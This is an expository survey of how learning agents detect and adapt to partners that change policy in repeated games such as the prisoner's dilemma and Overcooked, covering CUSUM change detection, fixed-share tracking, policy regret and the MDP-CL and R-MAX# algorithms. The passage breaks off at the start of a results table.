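# Cooperating with partners whose policies change during interaction

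## Partners, policies and the ways they change

Cooperation depends on what each side can expect of the other. An agent (a person or a computer program) can learn over many rounds how its partner tends to behave and settle on a good response, but that response stays good only while the partner keeps behaving the same way. The partner may still be learning, change its plans partway through, or be replaced by another. Researchers in game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several parties), machine learning and laboratory studies of people have asked how an agent can notice such a change and adapt without destroying the existing cooperation.

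"Partner" here means the other player in any interaction, including one whose interests partly conflict with the agent's. Many papers use "opponent" instead, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses that word even for a teammate.

### The game and its vocabulary

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and earn points as follows (the agent's points come first):

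| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, each earns only 1 point, when cooperating would have earned them 3 each. Repeating the game lets each player respond to the other's earlier moves, which gives both a reason to cooperate now. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points per player per round, still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

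A policy is a rule that gives a player's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what the player has observed so far. "Always defect" is a policy. So is tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. A partner is stationary if its policy stays the same throughout the interaction, even if its actions vary. For example, a partner playing tit-for-tat may cooperate for twenty rounds, defect in the next and then cooperate again without changing its policy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class tit-for-tat as stationary because the rule refers to past actions and never to the round number.

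An observer who sees only a partner's actions can easily misjudge whether its policy has changed. Suppose a partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. Its behavior changes, but its policy has been the same since the first round, and the agent could have avoided the change by continuing to cooperate. Another partner might cooperate for fifty rounds and defect for the next fifty, whatever the agent does. It is more useful to count this as two policies than as one that depends on the round number, because the agent can't predict the later defections from anything it sees in the first fifty rounds.

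The best response to a partner's policy is the policy that earns the agent the most against it. If the partner always cooperates, the best response is to defect in every round. If the partner plays tit-for-tat and both players know the game will last a hundred rounds, the best response is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, which earns 302 points, while constant defection would earn 104. So the best response to one of these partners does badly against the other.

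The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so the only problem is coordination. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides cooperative learning along this line and identifies a difficulty with each kind of reward. When players share a reward, they cannot tell from it whose action earned it. Separate rewards are easier to learn from, but players who follow them can get stuck in an outcome that is worse for everyone. A partner who changes policy in a mixed-motive game may be starting to exploit the other player. In a common-payoff game the partner gains nothing by doing harm, but after the change the two players may no longer follow the same convention. Games of pure conflict leave no room for cooperation, but *Open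 Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that they make up only a small part of the possible two-player games.

### Switch, drift and replacement

A switch occurs when the same partner abruptly changes from one policy to another. In an example from Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, the partner starts with a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise, and later changes to tit-for-tat. The two policies produce identical moves as long as both players cooperate, so the agent cannot detect the switch until a player defects.

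Drift is a gradual change in a partner's policy. The same survey describes a partner that at first picks each of its actions with equal probability and then shifts a little towards one of them in every round. In the survey's formal definition, adaptation is slow if the distance between the partner's policies in successive rounds always stays below some small number. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that starts by cooperating half the time and becomes one percentage point less likely to cooperate each round will always defect after fifty rounds, without ever changing abruptly.

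Replacement means swapping one partner for another, with or without an announcement, either during an episode (one complete play of a game or task) or between episodes. *CooT* (2025) describes an experiment on replacement in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share the reward for the soups they deliver. The experimenters let an agent play a few episodes with one partner, then suddenly paired it with another that had different habits. One partner had been trained to keep moving, another to stand still and a third to leave the dishes alone. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to do as well with the new partner as it did without a preceding replacement.

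That experiment was a stand-in for people who change strategy in the middle of a task. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, because an unannounced replacement and a change of strategy look alike to the agent at first. But they differ in what the partner remembers. A new partner playing tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, however the agent treated the last partner, while an existing partner who switches to tit-for-tat may start by retaliating for the agent's latest defection. Replacement also does not require partners that can change. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of tasks, an agent meets eight partners in a row, each with a fixed policy.

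Whether a partner's policy switches, drifts or is replaced, a learning agent experiences it as a change in its environment. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, normally assumes that the odds of each result stay fixed for a given situation and action. With a partner present, those odds also depend on the partner. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns the agent 3*q* points a round on average, and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. If *q* falls from 1 to 0, the average for cooperating falls from 3 points to 0, although the rules of the game and the agent's own policy have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states this generally and concludes that single-agent learning algorithms lose their guarantees of settling on a good policy. *Online Change-point Detection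 for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about teammates.

Whether a partner's policy seems to change can depend on the agent's memory. An agent that records the previous round's moves can learn that a tit-for-tat partner cooperates after the agent cooperates, and for that agent the environment is fixed. An agent that records nothing gets 3 points for cooperating in some rounds and 0 in others, and cannot tell this partner from one whose policy is changing.

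A partner that learns adds a further complication, because the agent's own behaviour then shapes the changes it has to follow. In the preprint *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) designed their training runs to isolate this effect. In some runs the partner stays fixed. In others it learns from its games with the agent, or learns on the same schedule in a separate copy of the world, where the agent cannot affect it. In another version, they reset the partner halfway through while the agent continues without a reset. Comparing the two kinds of learning partner shows what the feedback between the players contributes beyond the effect of the partner changing.

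### What a late reaction costs, and a hasty one

Return to the partner that cooperates for fifty rounds and then defects for fifty. Three agents, all of them cooperative at the start, fare as follows:

| Agent's policy | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 49 | 199 |
| Cooperates for five rounds after the change, then defects | 150 | 45 | 195 |

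Tit-for-tat loses one point, in round 51, because it can copy a defection only after it has happened. An agent loses one more point for each further round of detection delay, the time between a partner's change and the moment the agent concludes that it has happened. An agent that never reacts loses fifty points.

An agent that defected in every round would have scored 300 points, more than any of the three, because this partner follows a script and does not retaliate. If the partner played tit-for-tat for the first fifty rounds instead of cooperating unconditionally, the constant defector's total would drop to 104, while the totals in the table would stay the same. Scripted partners are convenient for measuring how fast an agent reacts, but they can make cooperation look pointless.

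On these numbers, the quickest reaction looks best only if players never make mistakes. In *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, Au and Nau (2006) study a version of the game in which each intended move has a small chance of being reversed. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the partner defects once by accident. The agent defects in reply, the partner copies that defection a round later, and the two go on defecting in alternation until another accident interrupts them. The agent now earns 0 and 5 by turns, which makes 35 points over fourteen rounds, counting from the accident. An agent that waits through as many as five defections would have let this one pass and earned 39. The four-point gap equals what the same patience lost when the partner really had changed, and it widens the longer the game goes on.

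Tit-for-tat's tournament record fits this account. According to Au and Nau, it still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperceiving a move. It came sixth of 21 in a rerun of the second tournament with a 10% chance, and 33rd of 165 in a 2005 competition where noise reversed one move in ten. The tournaments had different competitors, so noise may not explain the whole decline.

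One remedy is to forgive. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores isolated accidents. However, a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round, which gives the partner an average of 4 points per round and the agent 1.5. It finished 30th in 2005, barely ahead of tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random, such as one in ten, and contrite tit-for-tat does not retaliate when punished for its own accidental defection. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the generous version highly effective among players who had not adapted to noise, and the contrite version even more effective among players who had.

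Au and Nau's program builds a model of the partner's recent behaviour, tolerates the first few moves that contradict it, and revises the model only if the contradiction persists. Seven of the nine versions they entered in a 2005 competition finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs whose designers had entered other programs to feed them points. The method relies on partners having clear habits, as most entries in that competition did. When a partner often moves at random, the model makes far fewer firm predictions that a move could contradict.

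### Five ways of coping

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five categories by how they deal with partners that may change. The categories are ordered from simple to sophisticated assumptions, but later categories do not necessarily produce better results. Some algorithms fit more than one category.

The simplest approach is to learn as if the partner's policy were stationary. Suppose the partner cooperates at random a quarter of the time. The agent correctly learns to defect, which earns an average of 2 points a round, compared with 0.75 for cooperating. If the partner then changes to tit-for-tat, the agent keeps defecting and earns 1 point a round when it could earn 3 by cooperating. It may never discover this, because tit-for-tat played against a constant defector looks just like constant defection.

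Algorithms that forget give recent rounds more weight than old ones or drop the old ones altogether. The designer has to guess how fast partners change, because estimates are unreliable if the memory is too short and outdated if it is too long.

Responding to target models means preparing for a particular class of partner, such as one that switches randomly among a few known policies. This is the largest of the five categories because guarantees are easier to prove against specific partners than against partners in general. However, an agent designed this way adapts poorly to policies its designer left out.

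Agents that learn models start without such a list and work out the partner's policy from play. They watch for signs that their model no longer fits and ideally recognise an old policy when it returns. They assume that changes are infrequent and that the partner is not reasoning about the agent.

Theory of mind drops the last of those assumptions. The agent supposes that its partner is modelling it and chooses a best response to what such a partner would do. This reasoning can continue through further levels, each adding more computation, but someone still has to specify the basic policies it starts from.

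### What each kind of evidence can answer

The claim that an agent "adapts to new partners" can mean very different things. In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) write that designers of multi-agent algorithms rely on assumptions such as familiar partner policies. They ask that any claim of adaptability specify what changes, when it changes, what adaptation the test allows and what counts as success. The available kinds of evidence differ on all four points.

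Theory can establish how quickly any agent could notice a change in its partner, and what it must give up to do so, if the partner meets the stated assumptions. Simulations with scripted switches test how close a particular method comes to those limits, since the experimenter knows the exact round of the change. Training experiments with deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn the policies, can show whether the methods still work in richer tasks and what happens when both players learn at once. Experiments with language models test whether a system that nobody trained for a particular game adjusts to a changed partner just by reading the history of play. Laboratory experiments on people measure how they respond when a partner's strategy changes, usually over short games with small stakes. Companies update deployed AI models while people and other programs depend on them,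 so observing these models can show whether such changes occur outside the laboratory and whether anyone notices. Without a controlled comparison, though, it is hard to say how an update affected cooperation.

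## Theory: how fast a change can be noticed and what noticing costs

In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, patience helped when a defection was an accident but lost the agent points when the partner had changed its policy. Statisticians who study change detection can work out how patient an agent should be if they know how the partner behaved before the change, how it would behave afterwards, and how many false alarms the agent can tolerate.

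### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a partner cooperates at random in 90% of rounds, whatever the agent does, and the agent wants to notice if that rate falls to 50%. A defection is five times as likely after the change as before it (50% against 10%), and cooperation is five ninths as likely. The agent can score each move by the natural logarithm of its ratio, which is +1.61 for a defection and −0.59 for cooperation. The running total of these scores tends to fall before the change and rise after it.

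The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") puts the total back to zero whenever it would become negative. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ)]), starting from *W*₀ = 0,

where *x*ₙ is the partner's move in round *n*, and *f*₀ and *f*₁ give the probability of that move before and after the change. The agent concludes that the partner has changed once *W* reaches a threshold. Without the floor at zero, a partner with a long record of cooperation could defect many times before the total recovered.

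With a threshold of 6.91, five defections in a row raise the alarm if the running score starts at zero. Three cooperative moves cancel one defection. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 1,000, so a bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) guarantees an average of at least 1,000 rounds before a false alarm. A lower threshold detects real changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random numbers whose average rises slightly at the 500th number. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect the change much sooner but also raises a false alarm at observation 112.

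The speed of detection depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average score per round after the change:

*D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) = Σ *f*₁(*x*) ln[*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)],

summed over the partner's possible moves. It is zero if the two policies give every move the same probability, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. Here it is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.51. To a first approximation,

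detection delay ≈ ln(1 / false-alarm rate) / *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to text from language models, explains the formula in terms of evidence. The numerator is the evidence an agent must collect before it may raise the alarm, and the divergence is the average evidence from each observation. At one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, the agent needs 6.91 units of evidence and gets 0.51 per round, so it takes about 14 rounds to notice the change. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved that, as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, no test can detect a change faster in the worst case than this formula predicts.

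The same calculation for other changes gives very different delays:

| Cooperation falls from 90% to | Divergence | Rounds to notice | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 14 | 16 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 156 | 47 |
| 85% | 0.012 | 565 | 85 |

The last column assumes that the agent cooperates until the alarm and loses 3 points for every additional defection. The agent loses more points in total to small changes than to blatant ones, because as changes get smaller, the delay grows faster than the loss per round shrinks. In a game of a hundred rounds, the agent would usually not notice a fall to 80%. A partner that wants to exploit the agent would therefore do better to change only a little. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies the detection of changes that someone is trying to hide.

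The delay in detecting a change depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, so allowing one false alarm per million rounds instead of one per thousand only doubles the delay, from 14 rounds to 27. The longer delay can be worthwhile, because false alarms can lose an agent many points. An agent that wrongly concludes that a tit-for-tat partner has changed, and defects for the remaining hundred rounds, earns 104 points in those rounds instead of the 300 it would have earned by cooperating.

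The divergence also depends on the direction of the change. If the partner later returns from 50% cooperation to 90%, the agent needs about 19 rounds to notice, compared with 14 for the original fall. Defections are rare from a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, so a few of them are strong evidence of a change. A run of cooperation is weaker evidence, because a partner that cooperates half the time will sometimes produce one by chance.

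All these figures assume that the agent knows the size of the change in advance. If it has tuned the test to a fall to 50% but the partner's cooperation rate falls only to 80%, the average score is 0.2 × 1.61 − 0.8 × 0.59 = −0.15. The total still tends to fall after the change, so only a chance run of defections will raise the alarm. The same happens with any fall that leaves the partner cooperating more than about 73% of the time. A test tuned to small changes avoids this, but it is slower to notice large ones.

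### Changes that need a probe

Detecting a policy change in a partner that responds to the agent requires a slightly different test, which scores each of the partner's moves by its probability given the previous round. Suppose the partner switches from tit-for-tat to constant defection, and accidents reverse one in ten of its moves. After the agent cooperates, the switch lowers the partner's chance of cooperating from 90% to 10%, which the agent can notice in about four rounds. After the agent defects, the chance is 10% under either policy, so the divergence is zero and an agent that keeps defecting can't detect the switch.

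The opposite switch, from always defecting to tit-for-tat, can leave both players stuck in mutual defection. If both are defecting when the partner switches, the partner keeps defecting because the agent does. The agent can detect the change only with a probe, a move made to see how the partner responds. In the game without accidents, with 20 rounds left, an agent that keeps defecting earns 20 points under either policy. It could instead cooperate for two rounds and watch the partner's second move. If the partner still always defects, the agent earns nothing in those two rounds, goes back to defecting and ends with 18 points. If the partner now plays tit-for-tat, it defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. The agent can then cooperate to the end and earn 57 points in total.

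So the probe risks 2 points for a possible gain of 37. If *p* is the chance that the partner has made this change, the probe is worth trying when 37*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds 2/39 (about 5%). With *n* rounds left, the threshold is 2/(2*n* − 1), which is about 1% for a hundred rounds and 22% for five.

A single cooperative move would lose fewer points. The agent could cooperate once and defect in the next round while it waits for the reply, which is worth trying if *p* exceeds 1/37. But the agent would then meet the partner's first cooperative move with a defection. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperating after the agent cooperates again, but a partner that never forgives a defection would not. Probing by defecting is risky for the same reason. With 20 rounds left, one defection against an unforgiving partner reduces the agent's total from 60 points to 24.

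A large literature on "multi-armed bandits" studies the general problem of how often to probe. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021) show in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* a standard algorithm failing when all the reward moves from one option to the other halfway through. By the end, it has divided its choices about equally between the two. It gives old results the same weight as new ones, so the option that used to be good still has a good average.

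Their notes also prove a limit that applies to every algorithm. An algorithm's regret is what it loses by not always choosing the best option. Let *R* be its regret over *T* rounds on a problem with two options that never change. If *R* grows more slowly than *T* and the game is long enough, the same algorithm has regret of at least *T*/(22*R*) on some problem with at most two changes. An agent keeps *R* small by almost never trying the inferior option, so it can miss the moment when that option becomes the better one.

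Jones and colleagues set how often an agent should try inferior options by balancing the reward lost on those trials against the reward lost by discovering a change late. This rate rises with the square root of the number of changes, so an agent that expects four times as many changes should probe twice as often. An algorithm called AdSwitch gets close to the best possible regret without being given the number of changes in advance, by basing the rate on the changes it has detected so far. It tests a discarded option several times almost in a row, because a change halfway through a test would muddle the result. *The Non-stationary Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Allesiardo, Féraud and Maillard, 2017) describes an algorithm that uses its routine exploration to detect when the best option changes, and then resets. R-MAX# and DriftER, two programs for playing against partners that switch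 policies, also explore to find changes that ordinary play would hide.

Bandit results only partly apply to games. In a bandit problem, the agent sees the payoff of an option as soon as it tries it. But an agent that has defected against a tit-for-tat partner and then switches to cooperation gets 0 in the first round and 3 in the second. If it tries only isolated cooperative moves and records the immediate payoff of each, it will conclude that cooperation yields nothing. If it defects in the next round, it will also attribute the resulting 5 points to defection.

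### Keeping up without an alarm

An agent with a few candidate policies can also adapt without deciding that its partner has changed. It gives each policy a weight, chooses among them at random in proportion to their weights, and shifts weight towards the ones that have recently done well.

Theorists judge such a method by comparing the agent's losses with a benchmark chosen in hindsight. The usual benchmark is the best single policy for the whole game, which is too easy a standard if the partner changes, because there may be no single policy that does well throughout. Tracking regret, also called shifting regret, uses a harder benchmark: the best sequence of policies with a limited number of switches. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) proved the first bounds on tracking regret in *Tracking the Best Expert*.

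Their fixed-share algorithm updates the weights in two steps. In the notation of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, let *p*ⱼ be the weight of policy *j*, *ℓ*ⱼ its loss in the latest round (between 0 and 1), and *d* the number of policies. Then

*v*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ exp(−*ηℓ*ⱼ) / Σᵢ *p*ᵢ exp(−*ηℓ*ᵢ)

new *p*ⱼ = *α*/*d* + (1 − *α*) *v*ⱼ.

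The first step reduces the weight of policies that did badly, at a speed set by *η*. The second step takes a fraction *α* of the total weight and divides it equally among all the policies. No weight can then fall below *α*/*d*, so a policy that has been useless for a long time can regain weight quickly. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes the two extremes, an ordinary Bayesian mixture at *α* = 0, where nothing is shared, and fixed weights at *α* = 1, where the agent never learns.

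In a simple coordination game, two players lose a point whenever they choose different sides. The partner chooses left for fifty rounds and right from then on, whatever the agent does. The agent's two policies are "always left" and "always right", with *η* = 0.5. If *α* = 0, the agent needs fifty rounds of right to cancel the fifty rounds of left before the weights are equal again. If *α* = 0.01, "always right" has the larger weight eight rounds after the switch. But it also keeps a weight of about 1.3% while the partner is steadily choosing left, so the agent picks the wrong side roughly once in eighty of those rounds.

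With the best settings of *α* and *η*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the tracking regret over *T* rounds is at most

√[(*Tm*/2) (ln *d* + ln(*eT*/*m*))],

where *m* is the number of stretches between switches, one more than the number of switches, and *e* is about 2.718. For two policies and 1,000 rounds this gives:

| Switches in the benchmark | Largest tracking regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66 |
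| 1 | 89 |
| 9 | 177 |
| 99 | 447 |

The bound grows a little more slowly than the square root of the number of stretches. With 99 switches, the bound is almost useless in the coordination game, since an agent that tossed a coin every round would lose about 500 points. The best settings depend on the number of switches, which the agent may have to guess.

Fixed share also requires knowing what every policy would have lost in each round, including policies the agent did not follow. The agent can easily calculate these losses in the coordination game because it sees which side the partner chose. TALENTS, a program for cooperating with unfamiliar partners, uses fixed share in a similar way to track which type of partner it is facing.

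### When the partner reacts

Working out what another policy would have lost from the partner's recorded moves is sound only if the partner would have made the same moves anyway. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this can go badly wrong. Compare two agents that each play a hundred rounds with tit-for-tat:

| Agent's policy | Points earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
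| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Tit-for-tat cooperated with the first agent in all hundred rounds. Constant defection against those same moves would have scored 500 points, so the first agent's ordinary regret is 200 points. Tit-for-tat cooperated with the second agent once and defected 99 times. Constant defection is the best response to those moves, so the second agent's ordinary regret is zero, even though it scored only 104 points.

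Policy regret corrects the comparison by asking what the partner would have done if the agent had behaved differently from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the agent's loss in round *t* as *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), a function of all its moves so far. Measured against the best constant action *y*,

ordinary regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*)

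policy regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*),

with averages taken if the agent randomises. Ordinary regret imagines that the agent secretly plays *y* while the partner goes on reacting to the original moves. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can "cheat" on this measure: if it keeps repeating a move that provokes the partner into making every option equally bad, its regret stops growing, although it has learned nothing about how to play well.

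The distinction affects how learning agents behave. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo explain that an agent that minimises ordinary regret learns to defect constantly against tit-for-tat. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) report that when two learners both minimise ordinary regret, their average behaviour converges to mutual defection. This is worth 0.2 per round in the paper's version of the game, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6. An agent cannot always keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) constructs a game in which a player can avoid either one but not both, and earns more by avoiding policy regret.

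The remedy is to stick with each option long enough to see how the partner responds. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks, repeat one action throughout each block, and give an ordinary bandit algorithm only the block's average result. Against tit-for-tat with ten-round blocks, switching from defection to cooperation earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, an average of 2.7. Switching from cooperation to defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, an average of 1.4. With blocks of three rounds or fewer, defection still has the higher average.

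For a fixed number of actions and a partner whose response depends only on the agent's last few moves, this method keeps policy regret growing no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The same rate holds against a benchmark with a fixed number of switches. In short games, though, the bound is too large to guarantee anything. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and a partner that remembers one move, its main term is about 2,130 points on the prisoner's dilemma payoff scale, which is more than the 2,000-point difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection over the whole game. After a million rounds, the same term falls to 0.2 points per round.

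De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm follows each policy for a block of rounds, one round longer each time it returns to that policy, and judges the policy only by what it earned while in use. This can establish cooperation with a willing partner, but it is poorly suited to a partner that changes its policy later. After a hundred blocks, a policy's record covers 5,050 rounds, so new results move the average very slowly. Blocks need to last longer than the partner's reaction to earlier moves but be much shorter than the time between its policy changes. If the partner changes policy nearly as fast as it reacts, no block length meets both conditions.

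### Partners outside the theorems

Arora and colleagues prove that a partner with a long memory can make any learner's policy regret grow in proportion to the length of the game. Their example is a partner that punishes the agent in every later round if its first move was the wrong one. The agent cannot know beforehand which move is wrong and cannot repair the mistake afterwards. De Farias and Megiddo exclude such partners by requiring "flexibility", which means that the average payoff from following a policy must eventually stop depending on what happened before. For example, a person who never trusts again after one betrayal does not meet this requirement.

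In a repeated game, the effect of a move can outlast the partner's memory. Pavlov cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. If the agent defects in round 1 while Pavlov cooperates, Pavlov defects in round 2, and it keeps defecting for as long as the agent cooperates. Pavlov would have kept cooperating if the agent had cooperated from the start, and the agent can restore cooperation by defecting once more. Liu and colleagues therefore criticise earlier theorems that limit how many of the agent's past moves can affect its current loss.

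Their own measure, repeated policy regret, compares the agent with policies that respond to the history and may change over time. They show that an agent cannot in general keep this regret low unless there are limits on both players' memories and on how much the benchmark policies change. One of their algorithms handles partners that change policy slowly. The others handle arbitrary change but need either a powerful optimisation routine, which the theory assumes is available, or a simplified version of the measure.

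Almost every result here is hard to apply to partners that learn. Basic CUSUM assumes that behaviour is stable before and after the change, and that each move is independent of the others. A learning partner may never be stable, and its behaviour depends on how the agent has treated it. Tracking regret allows for many changes but assumes the agent does not influence them. Learning also cannot catch up with drift that never slows down. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, note that if the payoffs keep moving by at least some fixed amount every round, even the best possible regret grows in proportion to the length of the game.

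In the same paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues warn about guarantees that hold only in the long run. MASTER, a general method for learning in changing environments, has close to the best possible growth in regret without knowing how often changes occur, but this guarantee leaves out the constants. Gerogiannis and colleagues worked them out and found that MASTER's tests for change cannot raise an alarm in any game shorter than 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion with two options and the settings its designers proposed. In shorter games, MASTER only restarts at random. In the paper's simulations of bandit problems with abrupt changes, algorithms that restarted when a change detector raised an alarm consistently did better.

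## Simulations with scripted switches: agents that detect a change and relearn

The CUSUM test gets close to the theoretical limit because it is given the partner's policies from before and after the change. A program in a repeated game is usually given neither, so it has to learn the partner's policy from play, detect when the partner's behavior no longer matches it, and learn again.

Researchers test agents that detect a change and relearn by pairing them with scripted partners. The experimenter writes a few stationary policies and switches the partner from one to another in a round that the agent does not know in advance. The experimenter can then measure how long the agent takes to detect each switch and compare its score with that of a perfect agent that plays the best response from the moment of each switch.

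Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, tested agents in a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector earns 4 points instead of the usual 5. The partner switched among tit-for-tat, Pavlov and constant defection. In some games it switched every 100 rounds. In others, which lasted 1,000 rounds, it had a 1% to 2% chance of switching each round. A perfect agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating with tit-for-tat or Pavlov, and 1 point a round by defecting against a constant defector.

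### MDP-CL: comparing an old model with a new one

MDP-CL takes its name from the Markov decision process, a table that gives, for each situation and each action, the odds of what happens next and the average reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the situation can be the pair of moves from the previous round. That makes four situations and two actions, or eight entries. The program works as follows:

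1. It moves at random for *w* rounds and counts what follows each action in each situation.
2. It works out which policy would earn the most if the counts are right, and plays that policy.
3. Meanwhile it builds a second model from later play, and every *w* rounds it measures the distance between the two models.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, *κ*, it discards both models and goes back to moving at random. Otherwise it keeps its policy and compares again *w* rounds later.

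A short window allows earlier detection but makes the models unreliable. With 25 random rounds and eight entries, each entry is estimated from about three observations, so two models of the same noisy partner can easily look different and trigger a false alarm. A high *κ* prevents these false alarms but also makes the agent miss small changes. The right settings depend on the game and the partner, and Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* that an agent can know the best *w* only after the game is over. MDP-CL also has no proven performance guarantees. *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) describes the work on it as empirical.

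MDP-CL stops exploring once it has a policy, so it can miss changes that it could detect only by exploring. In one 700-round game, the partner switched from constant defection to tit-for-tat at round 400, and MDP-CL kept defecting. A switch from constant defection to Pavlov is easier to notice because Pavlov cooperates after a round of mutual defection.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also tested MDP-CL on a hidden change in a bargaining game. MDP-CL played a buyer who valued an item at 10. The seller at first accepted nothing below 8, but halfway through became willing to accept 6 from a buyer who waited. MDP-CL kept paying 8. When the researchers made it take random actions 40% of the time throughout the game, its average gain per negotiation rose from 1.73 to 1.80. At 90%, the gain fell to 1.39 because the agent rarely used what it had learned.

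### R-MAX#: giving every observation an expiry date

R-MAX# explores more systematically. It builds on an older algorithm, R-max, which assumes that any action it has not yet tried *m* times will earn the highest reward in the game. This assumption leads the agent to try every action, and the rewards it receives then replace the assumed ones. R-MAX# also erases any entry in the table that is more than *τ* rounds old and goes back to assuming the highest reward for that action.

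After a long run of mutual defection, for example, the entries for cooperation expire, so the agent expects 4 points from cooperating and tries a few cooperative moves. These moves can reveal that the partner has switched to tit-for-tat.

The choice of *τ* can make the program better or worse than one that never checks for changes. In the bargaining game, with the seller's change at round 100, average gains were:

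| Rounds before an entry expires | Average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 1.64 |
| 80 | 2.03 |
| 100 | 2.16 |
| 120 | 1.94 |
| 140 | 1.75 |
| Never (R-max) | 1.79 |

The best value of *τ* matches the time of the switch, which the experimenters knew but the agent did not. With *τ* at 60, the agent explored once needlessly before the switch. With *τ* at 140, it found the change too late to benefit much.

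R-MAX# does have a formal guarantee. Let *k* be the number of entries in the table, *H* the number of steps the agent plans ahead, *ε* the error it tolerates in its average reward, and *δ* the permitted chance of failure. If

*τ* = (2*mkH*/*ε*) ln(*k*/*δ*),

then after a switch the agent will, with probability above 1 − *δ*, learn a policy whose expected reward is within 2*ε* of the best possible. The time this takes grows in proportion to *H*³/*ε*³, among other factors. The proof assumes that the agent's table can represent the partner's policy well enough for planning, that the agent revisits every entry within a limited time, and that the partner keeps each policy for at least 2*τ* rounds.

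The experiments were far from meeting these conditions. With eight entries, *m* = 2, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives a *τ* of about 1,600 rounds even for an agent that plans only one step ahead, whereas the main prisoner's dilemma test used *τ* = 55. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say that their assumptions may be too strong to describe how the program performs in practice.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

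The table shows average points per round over 100 games against the partner that switched at random, with each program on its best settings. WoLF-PHC is a general learning algorithm that changes its policy quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning.

| Agent | 2% chance of a switch | 1% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
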